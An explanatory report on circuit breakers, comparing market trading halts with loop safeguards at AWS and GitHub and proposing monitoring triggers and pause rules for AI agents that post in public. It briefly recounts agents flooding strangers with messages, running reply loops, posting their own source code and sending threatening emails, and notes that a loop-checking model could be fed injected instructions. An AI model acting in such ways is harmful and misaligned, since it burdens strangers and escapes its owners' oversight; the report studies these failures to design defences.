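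A falling price also attracts buyers who expect to profit from the low price, and their purchases can end the fall. Nobody makes money by joining a spammed thread to calm it down. People who receive the messages are more likely to leave, while any bots in the thread keep posting.

The other advantage is central control. Every E-mini trade goes through the CME, so one pause stopped every program at once, including those whose owners hadn't noticed a problem. A forum's operator can lock a thread and Wikipedia can block an account, but nobody can pause email. An agent that loses access to one channel may also continue in another. Even in 2010, the pause in Chicago didn't stop shares from falling elsewhere.

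Agents' one advantage over trading programs is that they are much slower. An agent that takes ten seconds to write each message would send 270 in the 45 minutes that Knight's program needed for 4 million trades. A person who is watching could step in after the first twenty or so. Knight's own money was at stake, and its senior staff saw the positions grow from the time the market opened. But when an agent floods a group chat, the people affected are mostly strangers, and its owner may not find out until one of them complains.

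## How circuit breakers halt and restart a system

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, and sets the conditions for restarting it. Its designer has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, how much activity to halt, how long to halt it, and who or what restarts it. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 and OpenClaw's bot loop protection are both examples. The table compares OpenClaw's guard with two American stock market rules, which the SEC explains in *Stock market circuit breakers*.

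| Choice | Market-wide halt | Single-share pause | OpenClaw's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | A share's price against its average over the last five minutes | Messages between two bots in one conversation |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% or 20% | 5% for most large companies, for 15 seconds | More than 20 in 60 seconds |
| What stops | All US share trading | Trading in that share | Replies within that pair |
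| Duration | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes | 60 seconds |
| Restart | By the clock, with an auction | By the clock | By the clock |

After 3:25 p.m., only a fall of 20% halts the whole market.

### Stock market halts since 2010

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and have changed the thresholds several times. In 1998, a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, then about 4%, was enough to stop trading for half an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. The exchanges worried that such early halts could cause panic selling, so they raised the first threshold to 10%. The 2010 crash, a fall of about 9%, stayed just below that threshold. In 2013, new SEC-approved rules lowered it to 7%.

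The single-share pause, also adopted after 2010, can miss a steady fall because its threshold moves with the price. In a steady fall, a share's five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes earlier, so the price is 5% below the average only if it is falling by about 2% a minute. A share that lost 1.9% a minute could fall by more than 17% in ten minutes without a pause. The market-wide halt doesn't have this problem, because it compares the index with a fixed price from the day before.

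Market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 9 March the S&P 500 recovered a little after the halt, but then fell again and closed 7.6% down. On 16 March it crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had begun normal trading, and closed 12% down.

In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and their advisers from large trading firms concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though they were judging their own rules. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes research by Chen, a finance professor at MIT. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it neared the threshold, and he thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

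The review led to a better restart. E-mini futures now resume trading ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so traders can see what buyers will pay before the shares reopen.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a threshold of 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. The halts may be explained by the magnet effect, in which a visible threshold draws prices towards it.

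Chen and three co-authors modeled how this could happen. During a halt, investors can't sell their shares while news keeps arriving. The closer a halt seems, the more of them want to sell before it starts, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall brings the halt closer still, so the breaker itself creates a feedback loop.

The researchers also examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold, trading volume rose and price swings grew at an increasing rate. This fits the model, but traders are usually reacting to bad news when a market has lost 6% in a day, so prices would probably swing more even without a breaker.

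A related rule, the price limit, stops a share from trading beyond a set price. Studies disagree on whether prices are drawn toward the limit as they approach it, which is called the magnet effect. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports that studies found the effect in Taiwan and Korea, although one of the two Taiwanese studies found only weak evidence of it for falling prices. In Treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back instead.

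WFE, the international industry body for exchanges, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts, which also counts against the magnet effect. But March 2020 is a poor test because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for the threshold to affect normal trading. The market drifted down to the threshold only on 18 March, over about two hours.

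The effect probably exists in some markets, but the evidence doesn't show how much it contributed to China's halts. A simpler explanation is that the threshold was too tight for a market whose prices normally move a lot. Chen recommends setting the threshold in proportion to those normal movements and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a falling price.

### The software circuit breaker

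In software, a circuit breaker usually sits between a program and a service it depends on, and counts failed requests. It has three states:

- **Closed:** requests go through as normal. The name comes from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every request without sending it.
- **Half-open:** the cooldown is over, and the breaker lets one trial request through.

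Suppose an agent tries to post on a forum every two seconds while the server is down. The breaker opens after five failures in a row and has a 60-second cooldown.

| Time | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The first attempt fails | Closed, 1 failure |
| 2 to 6 seconds | Three more attempts fail | Closed, 4 failures |
| 8 seconds | The fifth attempt fails | Open |
| 10 to 66 seconds | The breaker rejects 29 attempts | Open |
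| 68 seconds | The breaker lets one trial through | Half-open |
| 69 seconds | The trial succeeds | Closed, 0 failures |

If the trial had failed, the breaker would have opened for another 60 seconds. If the server never recovered, the agent would make about 1,440 trials a day instead of 43,200 attempts. The lower rate protects the forum's server, but the retry loop continues. To end it, the program could stop after ten failed trials and notify the owner.

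The 29 rejected attempts never reach the forum, but if the model chose each one, the owner still pays for 29 model calls. Pausing the whole agent until the cooldown ends would be cheaper.

A breaker that counts failures can't detect a loop in which every action succeeds, so it would never have opened for the WhatsApp agent that answered its own posts. If a forum publishes each post but returns a timeout error, the breaker allows five copies of the post before it opens and one more with each trial. The program could use a harmless request, such as reading a page, as the trial, but that wouldn't show whether posting works again.

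### Growing and randomised delays

Programs also need to space out their retries. A common method is to double the delay after each failure, from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and so on. A program that does this makes 12 attempts in the first hour, compared with 3,600 if it retried every second.

Doubling the delay doesn't help much when many programs fail at the same moment. Suppose a chat service can accept 100 connections a second, and a brief fault disconnects 1,000 agents at once. If they all wait 1 second, they return together and overload the service. If every connection fails, they return together 2 seconds later, then 4 seconds after that. Each time, the service gets ten times as many requests as it can handle.

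Random delays solve this. If each agent waits a random time of up to 16 seconds, about 63 return each second, and the service can accept them all. A breaker's cooldown should also be partly random, because otherwise 1,000 breakers that opened together will send their trial requests together.

### Safeguards at AWS and GitHub

AWS Lambda is an Amazon service that runs a customer's function, a small program, whenever a certain event occurs. The event might be a message arriving in a queue. If the function writes its result to the same queue, it triggers itself. AWS (2023) introduced a safeguard against such loops, and AWS (2026) extended it to all commercial regions. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how it works:

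1. Each event carries a count of how many times it has already triggered the function.
2. When the function passes the event on, AWS's software updates the count.
3. After about 16 calls in one chain, Lambda blocks the next call and notifies the customer.

Only that chain stops. The safeguard is on by default, and a new event starts a new chain with its own count.

Because Lambda counts rounds rather than messages per minute, the safeguard catches slow loops as well as fast ones. Email servers also count "Received" lines, but that count restarts with every reply, while Lambda's carries over to the function's new messages. Two chat agents would need a count that carries over in this way to end a reply loop, so both agents' programs would have to pass it on and the chat service would have to preserve it. AWS has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since Lambda can't detect a loop that runs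 through Amazon's DynamoDB database or a function that uses outdated AWS software.

A limit on rounds may also allow a very large number of calls. Suppose every call writes two new events, and each carries its own count. By the sixteenth round, the function has run

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 32,768 = 65,535 times.

The limit works well at a reply number of 1, but at 2 or more the program also needs a limit on the total.

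Lambda's notification can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, though a counter records the blocked call immediately. If Lambda only sent a warning and left the customer to stop the loop, thousands of calls could go through before the customer acted.

GitHub has a stricter safeguard for workflows, which are automated jobs that start when something happens in a code repository. A workflow that tidies newly uploaded code, for instance, would otherwise trigger itself when it uploaded the tidied version. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events a workflow creates with its own access token don't start new workflows. This rule has no threshold or cooldown because it removes the feedback path. Filtering out WhatsApp messages marked "fromMe" would do the same.

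GitHub makes an exception for two event types that start workflows on request. When a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), the resulting runs wait until a person with write access approves them. Developers who want one workflow to trigger another automatically can use a personal access token instead, but the rule doesn't apply to those tokens, so it would not protect an AI agent that uses its owner's token.

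### Proposals for markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a flash crash among trading agents could spread to the wider economy. They propose three layers of oversight: automated monitors that flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer that can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts who review the hardest cases.

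*Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes circuit breakers by name. Its suggested triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a shared resource. The response could start with higher fees or rate limits for particular agents and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume only after the problem had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

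This restart rule is better than a fixed cooldown if the cause is still present, but it could keep harmless agents waiting a long time. The suggested triggers also need care, because a sudden rise in transactions could just as easily come from a busy day as from a runaway loop. The sell program in 2010 wrongly treated rising volume as a sign of demand. The paper doesn't set thresholds or durations, and neither proposal has been tested. The researchers call for prototypes of several market designs, starting with narrow uses.

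*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian report, also recommends breakers with several levels, along with a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. For shared resources, it argues that the trigger conditions must be hidden so that agents can't game them. Secrecy would reduce any magnet effect but also make it harder for careful owners to keep their agents below the threshold. An agent that trips a breaker repeatedly could still work out the approximate threshold.

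The closest thing to a test is a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade after price changes and a fake headline about a fraud investigation. They then simulated a market for a single stock, worth $100 a share, with up to 800 agents that followed these measured decisions. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes.

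The researchers compared the American single-share pause with two controls that work without calling a model. The first freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. Judging by the market's normal random movements, a fall of roughly 0.2% was enough. The second stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. These are average results with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model:

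| Control | Deepest fall after the fake headline | Deepest fall in a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| American single-share pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 3% loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The American pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. A threshold of 0.2% would be far too tight for halting the whole market, but the freeze could use it because it stopped only the agents, while other traders kept buying.

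The action a control takes at its threshold also matters. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a rule that sold the agent's shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A breaker for a chat agent could fail in a similar way if it posted a notice about the pause and another bot replied.

Varying the agents' timing also helped. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs, down from 100% on the standard cycle. But 600 agents still crashed it in 97%, so varied timing can't replace a halt.

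The simulation can't test for a magnet effect, because the models didn't know about any freeze when they made their decisions. It also includes traders who always buy when the price falls below $100, which have no equivalent in a spammed forum. Tests in real markets are still missing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a November survey, found no study that applied market-level measures to live trading by agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise found no studies of the market impact of many agents at scale.

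### What a halt costs

Every breaker sometimes stops useful work. In the simulation, the freeze halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times in an average calm hour and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 and still gave good protection when combined with the loss limit. On Lambda, a customer described in *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution* had apparently built a loop on purpose, and the safeguard stopped it at the sixteenth call. AWS lets customers turn detection off for such functions, but then it won't stop an accidental loop in the same function.

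A halt can also affect work unrelated to the loop. Lambda can process several queued messages as a batch. If one message in the batch has exceeded the limit, AWS drops the whole batch.

Some tasks are worse half done than not started. Suppose an agent renames a wiki article and must update 200 links to it. If a breaker stops it after 100, the other links still point to the old title. If the agent has no record of its progress and restarts from the beginning, it repeats the first 100 edits and may trip the breaker again. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for safe ways to resume interrupted work, and for a record of any tasks the agent has passed to others. Lambda can save stopped events in a separate queue for the customer to examine. AWS warns against letting that queue trigger the same function, because that would start another loop.

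Restarting can bring the problem back if work piled up during the halt. An agent that receives 50 messages while paused might answer all of them as soon as the cooldown ends. In Wang and Saxena's version of the American pause, the agents' orders queued until trading resumed, which may be one reason the pause reduced the outside crash much less than the freeze did. Discarding an agent's queued messages avoids the burst, but some may be from people who need an answer.

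Halted activity can also move elsewhere or happen later. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites simulations in which price limits made volatility spill over and interfered with trading. When editors blocked the Wikipedia agent, it moved to its blog and Moltbook. A breaker in the agent's own program could cover every channel at once, but a false alarm would stop all the agent's messages, including any to its owner asking for help.

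## Monitoring triggers for agents that post in public

A monitoring trigger is a measured condition that causes a circuit breaker to pause an agent or raise an alert. Triggers are hard to choose for public channels because runaway loops have few observable features in common.

### The cases compared

| Case | What fed the loop | Speed | Did the text repeat? | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
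| Booksellers, 2011 | Each price set the other | One round a day | No, the price rose | Biologists shopping for the book | A person corrected the price |
| Boyd's agent | Unknown | Over 500 messages, time unknown | Unknown | Boyd | Unknown |
| WhatsApp group echo | The agent's own posts | One reply per post | Unknown | Someone who reported the bug | Unknown |
| Ash and Flux | An instruction to answer each other | About an hour in all | No | The researchers who started it | The agents cancelled their jobs |
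| Sonnet's vending business | A repeated prompt and its own earlier claims | 685 messages after its "final response" | Towards the end | Researchers | The run ended |
| Claudius and its manager | Each other's messages | All night | The themes did | Staff | Firmer instructions |
| Accounting agent | A tool that kept failing | 4 calls a second | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT | Each undid the other's edit | 10 reverts a day on one article | Yes | Wikipedia editors | The developer fixed the bug |
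| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Each undid the other's edit | 1.4 reverts a month | Yes | Nobody for over two years | Unknown |
| Fund's sell program, 2010 | Trading volume it had helped to create | 2,600 contracts a minute | Similar orders | The exchange's software | Probably a five-second pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No record of finished orders | 1,500 trades a second | Similar orders | Senior staff | Unclear, after a repair that made it worse |

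The fastest of these loops ran almost three billion times as fast as the slowest, so no single rate limit could catch them all without also stopping most useful bots. Repeated text is also an unreliable sign of a loop, since Ash and Flux wrote something new in every message. Software detected the loop and acted on it in only one case.

The table leaves out the AI Village's emails to strangers and the duplicate comments on Moltbook because they probably weren't loops, though the people who received them would still have wanted something to stop the messages.

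### Loop detectors in agent software

Most agent programs look for loops in the agent's tool requests. They compute a short code, or fingerprint, from the tool name and inputs in each request and count how often each fingerprint appears. Many also check whether the tool returned the same result.

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector that keeps the last 30 requests. It warns at 10 repeats, and at 20 it blocks the request if the results were also identical. The detector is off by default, and the developers recommend it mainly for smaller models. A separate guard, on by default, checks the next few requests after the program shortens a conversation that has outgrown the context. It ends the run if the agent makes the same request with the same result three times.

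OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has much lower thresholds. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, it also looks for an agent that sends several messages in a row without hearing from the user. The detector compares the model's stated reasoning as well as the request, so an agent that explains the same action differently each time may go undetected.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, checks for repeated tool requests and repeated sentences, according to code from Google (2025). A comment in *loop guard.rs*, part of another agent program, gives Gemini CLI's threshold as five identical requests. In long tasks, Gemini CLI also uses a language model to read the recent turns and judge whether the agent is stuck. Its settings list a fast model for this check and a stronger one to double-check the result. Loop detection is on by default, but the number of turns in a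 session is unlimited.

| | OpenClaw | OpenHands | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same request repeated | Warning at 10, block at 20 | 4, with the same result | 5 |
| Same request keeps failing | 10 for a tool that doesn't exist | 3 | No separate limit found |
| Two requests alternate | Warning at 10, block at 20 | 6 cycles | No separate limit found |
| Judgement by a model | No | No | From turn 40 |
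| Count restarts with | Each run | Each message from the user | Each new prompt |

Suppose an agent keeps posting the same announcement because the forum returns a timeout error, even though every copy has gone up. OpenHands would flag the loop after three copies and Gemini CLI after about five. OpenClaw would stop it after about twenty, but only if the owner had turned on its detector. If the model reworded the announcement each time, none of these tools would count the posts as repeats, because their fingerprints would differ.

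The last row of the table shows the main weakness of these detectors for agents in public channels. In the WhatsApp echo, every reply was a new run containing one message, so OpenClaw's count would have restarted each time. Gemini CLI would have the same problem if each incoming message counted as a new prompt. OpenHands counts from the user's last message, and a developer who connects it to a chat room may well pass other bots' messages to it as the user's, which would also restart the count. These detectors cover the agent's inner cycle of tool requests and results, so they can miss a loop in the outer cycle of incoming messages and replies.

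OpenClaw's developers restart the count on purpose, so that repeats from a scheduled job's earlier runs don't carry over. A count that continued across runs would need to exclude such jobs, for instance by covering only what the agent posts and not what it reads.

### False alarms in the existing detectors

In early 2026, Gemini CLI's model-based loop check was interrupting useful work, such as adding the same header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced this to several causes. The checking model received only the recent turns, so it couldn't tell that the user had asked for the repetition. It also had no instruction to compare the inputs of the agent's actions, so edits to different files looked alike. The model now receives the original request and an instruction to compare inputs, and checking starts at turn 40 instead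 of turn 30.

An automated reviewer pointed out that showing the request to the checking model creates a new risk, because someone could write a request that the model treats as instructions. In a public channel, the request may come from a stranger or another bot.

Simpler checks raise false alarms too. LyalinDotCom reported in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that Gemini CLI gave a loop warning when a single search was slow. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user asked the coding program Cursor for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer has 128 digits, including 98 zeros in a row, and Cursor cut it off as a repeating pattern.

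Two research designs limit such errors in different ways. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that compares each request with the previous 20 and asks the user about a suspected loop within three repeats. The user's permission covers one further attempt. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) uses small models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A rule that takes little compute first flags repeated actions. The model then judges whether it is stuck, and although it can be wrong, it has to judge only the few cases the rule has flagged.

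### Seven proposed triggers

The triggers below cover both an agent's posts and its tool requests. The thresholds are proposals for an agent that chats and sends email on one person's behalf, and nobody has tested them in use. Other kinds of agents would need different thresholds.

| Trigger | Proposed threshold | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical posts | Third post in 24 hours with at least 90% of the same words | Agent software, channel operator |
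| Automated turns since a person last spoke | 10 in one conversation | Agent software, channel operator |
| Messages per recipient | 3 a day without an answer, or 10 new recipients a day | Agent software, channel operator |
| Consecutive failures | 5 for the same action | Agent software |
| Total messages or spending | 200 messages or $20 a day | Owner, agent software, model provider |
| No change in the task's state | 10 actions that should have changed it | Agent software, once the owner has defined the state |
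| Drift in similarity or tone | Cumulative sum above 1.0 | Agent software, channel operator |

The agent's software is the best place for most triggers because it can count the agent's actions across every channel it uses. A channel's operator sees only activity in that channel, not the agent's failed requests or spending. But the operator can also count posts from other people's bots, including those whose owners have set no limits. The owner can usually set a budget and decide whom the agent may contact, but can't watch every message.

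### Turns without a person

The count of consecutive bot posts goes up by one whenever any bot posts in a conversation and returns to zero when a person writes. It is the best of the seven triggers for catching reply loops because it doesn't depend on how fast the bots post or how they word their posts.

The relay between Ash and Flux lasted about an hour. The researchers withdrew the claim that it lasted nine days, but that version is still a useful test of a slow loop. At 60,000 tokens in nine days, the agents would have used about 6,700 tokens a day, or about 22 messages if each had 300 tokens. OpenClaw's guard allows a pair of bots 20 messages a minute, so it would never have triggered. A limit of ten automated turns would have stopped the relay after about 11 hours, or after two minutes if the agents had exchanged five messages a minute.

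The count also would not have triggered an alert during the false alarm, when the owner took Flux down over an exchange that a person kept prompting. The person sent a prompt about every four messages, so the count would never have reached ten.

A count that resets whenever a person posts can miss a real loop in a busy room. If two bots exchange a message every minute and somebody makes an unrelated remark every five minutes, the count keeps resetting. The software could instead reset it only when a person addresses one of the bots. Bots can also avoid the limit by moving to a new thread. OpenClaw has addressed this on Telegram by applying its limit for a pair of bots across all topics in a group.

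The software also has to distinguish people's messages from the agent's own. In the WhatsApp echo, OpenClaw treated the agent's own posts as new messages. A counter with the same error would have reset at every reply. The first limit to take effect would then have been the daily limit of 200 messages, after about 33 minutes if each reply took ten seconds.

Agents meant to work alone need a trigger other than a turn limit. The Vending-Bench agents ran a business for months without hearing from a person, so a limit of ten turns would have stopped the profitable runs along with the breakdowns.

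### Copies, recipients and failures

The software can measure similarity by dividing the number of words two posts share by the number of distinct words across both. "Sorry, something went wrong" and "Sorry, something went wrong again" share four of five words, a similarity of 0.8, so the pair would stay below the threshold. Changing one word in a post of thirty distinct words leaves a similarity of 29/31, or 0.94. Short error notices may therefore need a lower threshold than long posts.

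This trigger would have flagged the duplicated comments on Moltbook at the third copy. Whoever ran the four accounts that posted them presumably wanted the copies, so the forum would have had to apply the trigger. It could also stop a bot that greets every new member with the same sentence, but owners could list such greetings as exceptions.

About nine in ten quick, repeated reverts on Wikipedia were routine maintenance, so an operator shouldn't block a bot for repetition alone. A 24-hour monitoring window would also have missed Mathbot and FrescoBot, which took about two months to make three reverts.

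Limits on recipients protect strangers even when nobody knows why an agent is sending so many messages. If Boyd's agent kept writing to his wife without an answer, a limit of three unanswered messages would have stopped those messages, and the limit on new recipients would have protected most of the random contacts. But if an agent uses its owner's account, the software has to separate the agent's messages from the owner's.

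A limit of ten new recipients a day for the whole AI Village project would have cut the 300 emails to about 140, if each went to a different address. A separate limit of ten for each agent might never have taken effect.

Counting failures would have worked best for the accounting agent. Five failed calls cost about $17, and if another 21 were already in progress when the fifth failed, the total would have been about $87 instead of $50,000. The trigger should count failures of each action separately, because an agent that reads a web page after every failed post never fails five times in a row. Counting failures doesn't help when every action succeeds, as in the WhatsApp echo.

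The daily total is a last resort for loops that the other triggers miss. It has to stop the agent when reached, unlike the $2 million limit on Knight's account. The total should carry over when the agent restarts, as Hou and colleagues recommend for limits in general, and also when the agent changes channel.

### No change in the task's state

An agent can keep acting without making progress. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to count groups of online servers. It made the same search three times and got the same server each time, because it never marked that server as visited. The task's state is the set of visited servers, which the agent's software can check without judging what the agent wrote.

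*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents. Its detector checks the record of the run for patterns such as a command repeated with the same error, or repeated reading without an edit. The detector follows fixed rules and doesn't call a model, so it adds no tokens to the run.

The state is harder to define for an agent in a public channel. In Sonnet's vending business, it could be the stock, the orders and the sales. A letter to the FBI changes none of these. For an agent that answers email, the state could be the number of open requests. The trigger should count only actions that are expected to change the state. Otherwise, an agent that checks an empty inbox every 30 minutes would set it off after five hours.

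A monitor should count a page's return to an earlier version as no change. Mathbot and FrescoBot switched a page back and forth between the same two versions, but so slowly that a trigger set to go off after ten returns to the same version would have taken more than a year. Slow loops therefore need a lower threshold. Someone would still have to check the page, because Wikipedia's bots also restored old redirects correctly after editors had changed an article's title back.

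This trigger would probably have missed the relay between Ash and Flux. They designed a protocol, wrote a skill and scheduled a job, so by any simple measure the state kept changing.

### Drift in similarity and tone

A single post that resembles the previous one is weak evidence of a loop, but a series of them is suspicious. Duan and colleagues applied CUSUM, a running total, to a model's internal states. It can also track repetition across posts if each post's score is its similarity to the previous post.

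With a reference value r of 0.6 and a threshold of 1.0, five posts might give:

| Post | Similarity to the previous post | Similarity minus 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.10 |

The fifth post sets off the trigger.

The method also works for prices. The booksellers' prices rose by 26.84% a round, which adds 0.238 to the natural logarithm of the price. With r = 0.05 and the same threshold, each round adds 0.188 to the total, and the sixth round sets off the trigger. A book that started at $100 would then have cost $416 rather than $23 million.

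Tone is a less exact trigger. Another model would have to score each message, for instance from 0 for calm to 1 for threatening. The limits on messages would have missed Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails to its wholesaler, because it sent only about one a day and the wholesaler seems to have answered. A rising tone score could have caught them well before the one-second deadline. But a tone score might also flag a customer-service agent that is calmly reporting a serious problem, so it is better suited to alerting a person than to stopping the agent automatically.

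### Calibrating the thresholds

An owner or operator can set the thresholds from normal traffic in four steps:

1. Run the triggers for a few weeks in a mode that records what they would have stopped but doesn't stop anything.
2. Have a person read the conversations that came closest to each threshold and mark any real loops.
3. Remove the real loops, then set each threshold so that it would have gone off in an acceptably small share of the rest, such as one in a thousand.
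4. Test the result on conversations from other weeks, and on a loop made on purpose between two test bots in a private room.

Duan and colleagues set the CUSUM threshold at the highest total that normal responses had reached, multiplied by a fixed factor. If that total were 0.8 and the factor 1.25, the threshold would be 1.0.

In a long conversation, it is safer to set r somewhat above the average score of normal posts. If r equals the average, as in their method, ordinary variation alone will eventually push the total past any threshold. With a threshold of 1.0 and scores that typically vary by 0.1, this would take somewhat more than a hundred normal posts on average. The example above would suit a channel where normal posts average a similarity of about 0.5.

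Small samples can't establish a low rate of false alarms. If a trigger raises none in n normal conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 conversations without a false alarm. An agent with 20 conversations a day would need five months to collect that many, so software developers can run this test more easily than individual owners.

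A false alarm rate of 0.1% is much easier for an agent's owner to handle than for a channel operator. An owner whose agent has 20 conversations a day would get one false alarm every 50 days. An operator with a million conversations a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily, which would take 50 hours to review at three minutes each.

Most of the alerts would also be false. If 100 of the million conversations were real loops and the trigger caught 90 of them, only 8% of the alerts would be real. The operator could require two triggers to fire before sending an alert, such as ten turns without a person and high similarity. If each trigger had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and their false alarms were independent, there would be one false alarm a day. In practice there would be more, since the same unusual conversation can set off both triggers.

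Normal traffic also changes. A new model may write longer posts or work in larger batches, so the thresholds need checking after every major update.

### What should follow a trigger

The mildest response is to tell the model that it may be in a loop. *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by another Gemini CLI developer, aishaneeshah, does this the first time the program detects a loop. The program interrupts the model, describes the suspected loop and asks it to rethink its approach. At the second detection, it ends the run, even if the new loop is of a different kind.

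A warning may not be enough to stop a small model from looping. When Lee and Choi gave written feedback to a model with 30 billion parameters, it repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases and later failed the task in 92.8%. Lee and Choi had more success when they asked the model for four alternative actions and removed those that matched the loop. Together with a check against stopping too early, this raised the model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%. They expect written feedback to work better with large models.

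A warning sent to the agent can become part of the loop. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, advises against sending the model repeated "duplicate call" errors and recommends that the program halt and let a person decide whether to resume.

OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models, lets developers choose how strongly to respond to a loop, from only observing it to blocking the repeated request or ending the run. According to its documentation, the program can't block repeated text because the model has already produced it. In a public channel, the software should therefore check each post after the model writes it and before anyone receives it.

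For an agent that posts in public, the responses could follow in this order:

1. **Slow down.** After the tenth automated turn, the software waits one minute before the next reply, then two, then four. Ten more replies would take 1,023 minutes, or about 17 hours. If a person joins in, the delay ends.
2. **Pause.** The software stops all posts in that conversation and doesn't pass new messages to the model. It posts no notice in the channel, since another bot might answer it.
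3. **Tell the owner.** The alert goes out by a separate route and includes the last few posts and the trigger that went off.
4. **Wait for a person.** The agent resumes only when its owner or another responsible person allows it, without first answering everything that arrived during the pause.

Triggers that most often raise false alarms, such as similar messages or a run of turns without a person, should only slow the agent down. Repeated failures, high spending and messages to many strangers justify an immediate pause, because the next few actions could do irreversible harm. The pause must not depend on somebody reading the alert, since nobody at Knight Capital acted on its 97 warning emails.

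Requiring a person to restart the agent is safer than a timed cooldown, which lets a slow loop continue in short bursts. But it makes false alarms more disruptive, because the agent may stay silent all night while its owner sleeps. An agent that handles urgent requests should therefore pass new messages to a person during the pause. The permission to restart could be narrow, like the single extra attempt in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*.

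None of these triggers would have caught Ash's two endless scripts, which posted nothing, or stopped Flux before it first posted its source code.

### Whether bots should answer bots at all

A simpler rule, that bots never answer other bots, would make much of this monitoring unnecessary. Email standards already include this rule for programs that send automatic replies. It needs no threshold or calibration, and a reply loop between two bots can't start if either follows it. Owners of OpenClaw agents can refuse messages from other bots on several channels by changing one setting.

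The rule would have prevented the relay between Ash and Flux and the nightly conversations between Claudius and its manager. It would not have stopped the accounting agent or the emails to charities, because neither involved an exchange between bots. It also depends on recognising bots, and agents like TomWikiAssist, which edited Wikipedia from an ordinary account, are not labelled as bots.

The rule would also forbid useful exchanges. Two scheduling agents may need six messages to agree on a time, and a code-review agent has to respond to changes that another agent proposes. On Wikipedia, AnomieBOT repaired the references that CyberBot II had broken. A strict ban would have left them broken until an editor noticed.

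A limit of ten automated turns would allow the six messages about the meeting and still end a loop. If all the bots in the room shared a single count and stopped when it reached ten, they could send at most ten messages for each one from a person, however many bots there were. But every loop would still run for ten messages, and the count works only if the software can tell people from bots.

The strict rule is the better default for email and for rooms full of strangers, because few owners there have agreed to let their agents talk to each other, and leaving a bot unanswered rarely does much harm. The limit of ten is more useful where owners want their agents to work together, with the daily total as a backup in case the agents keep starting new conversations.
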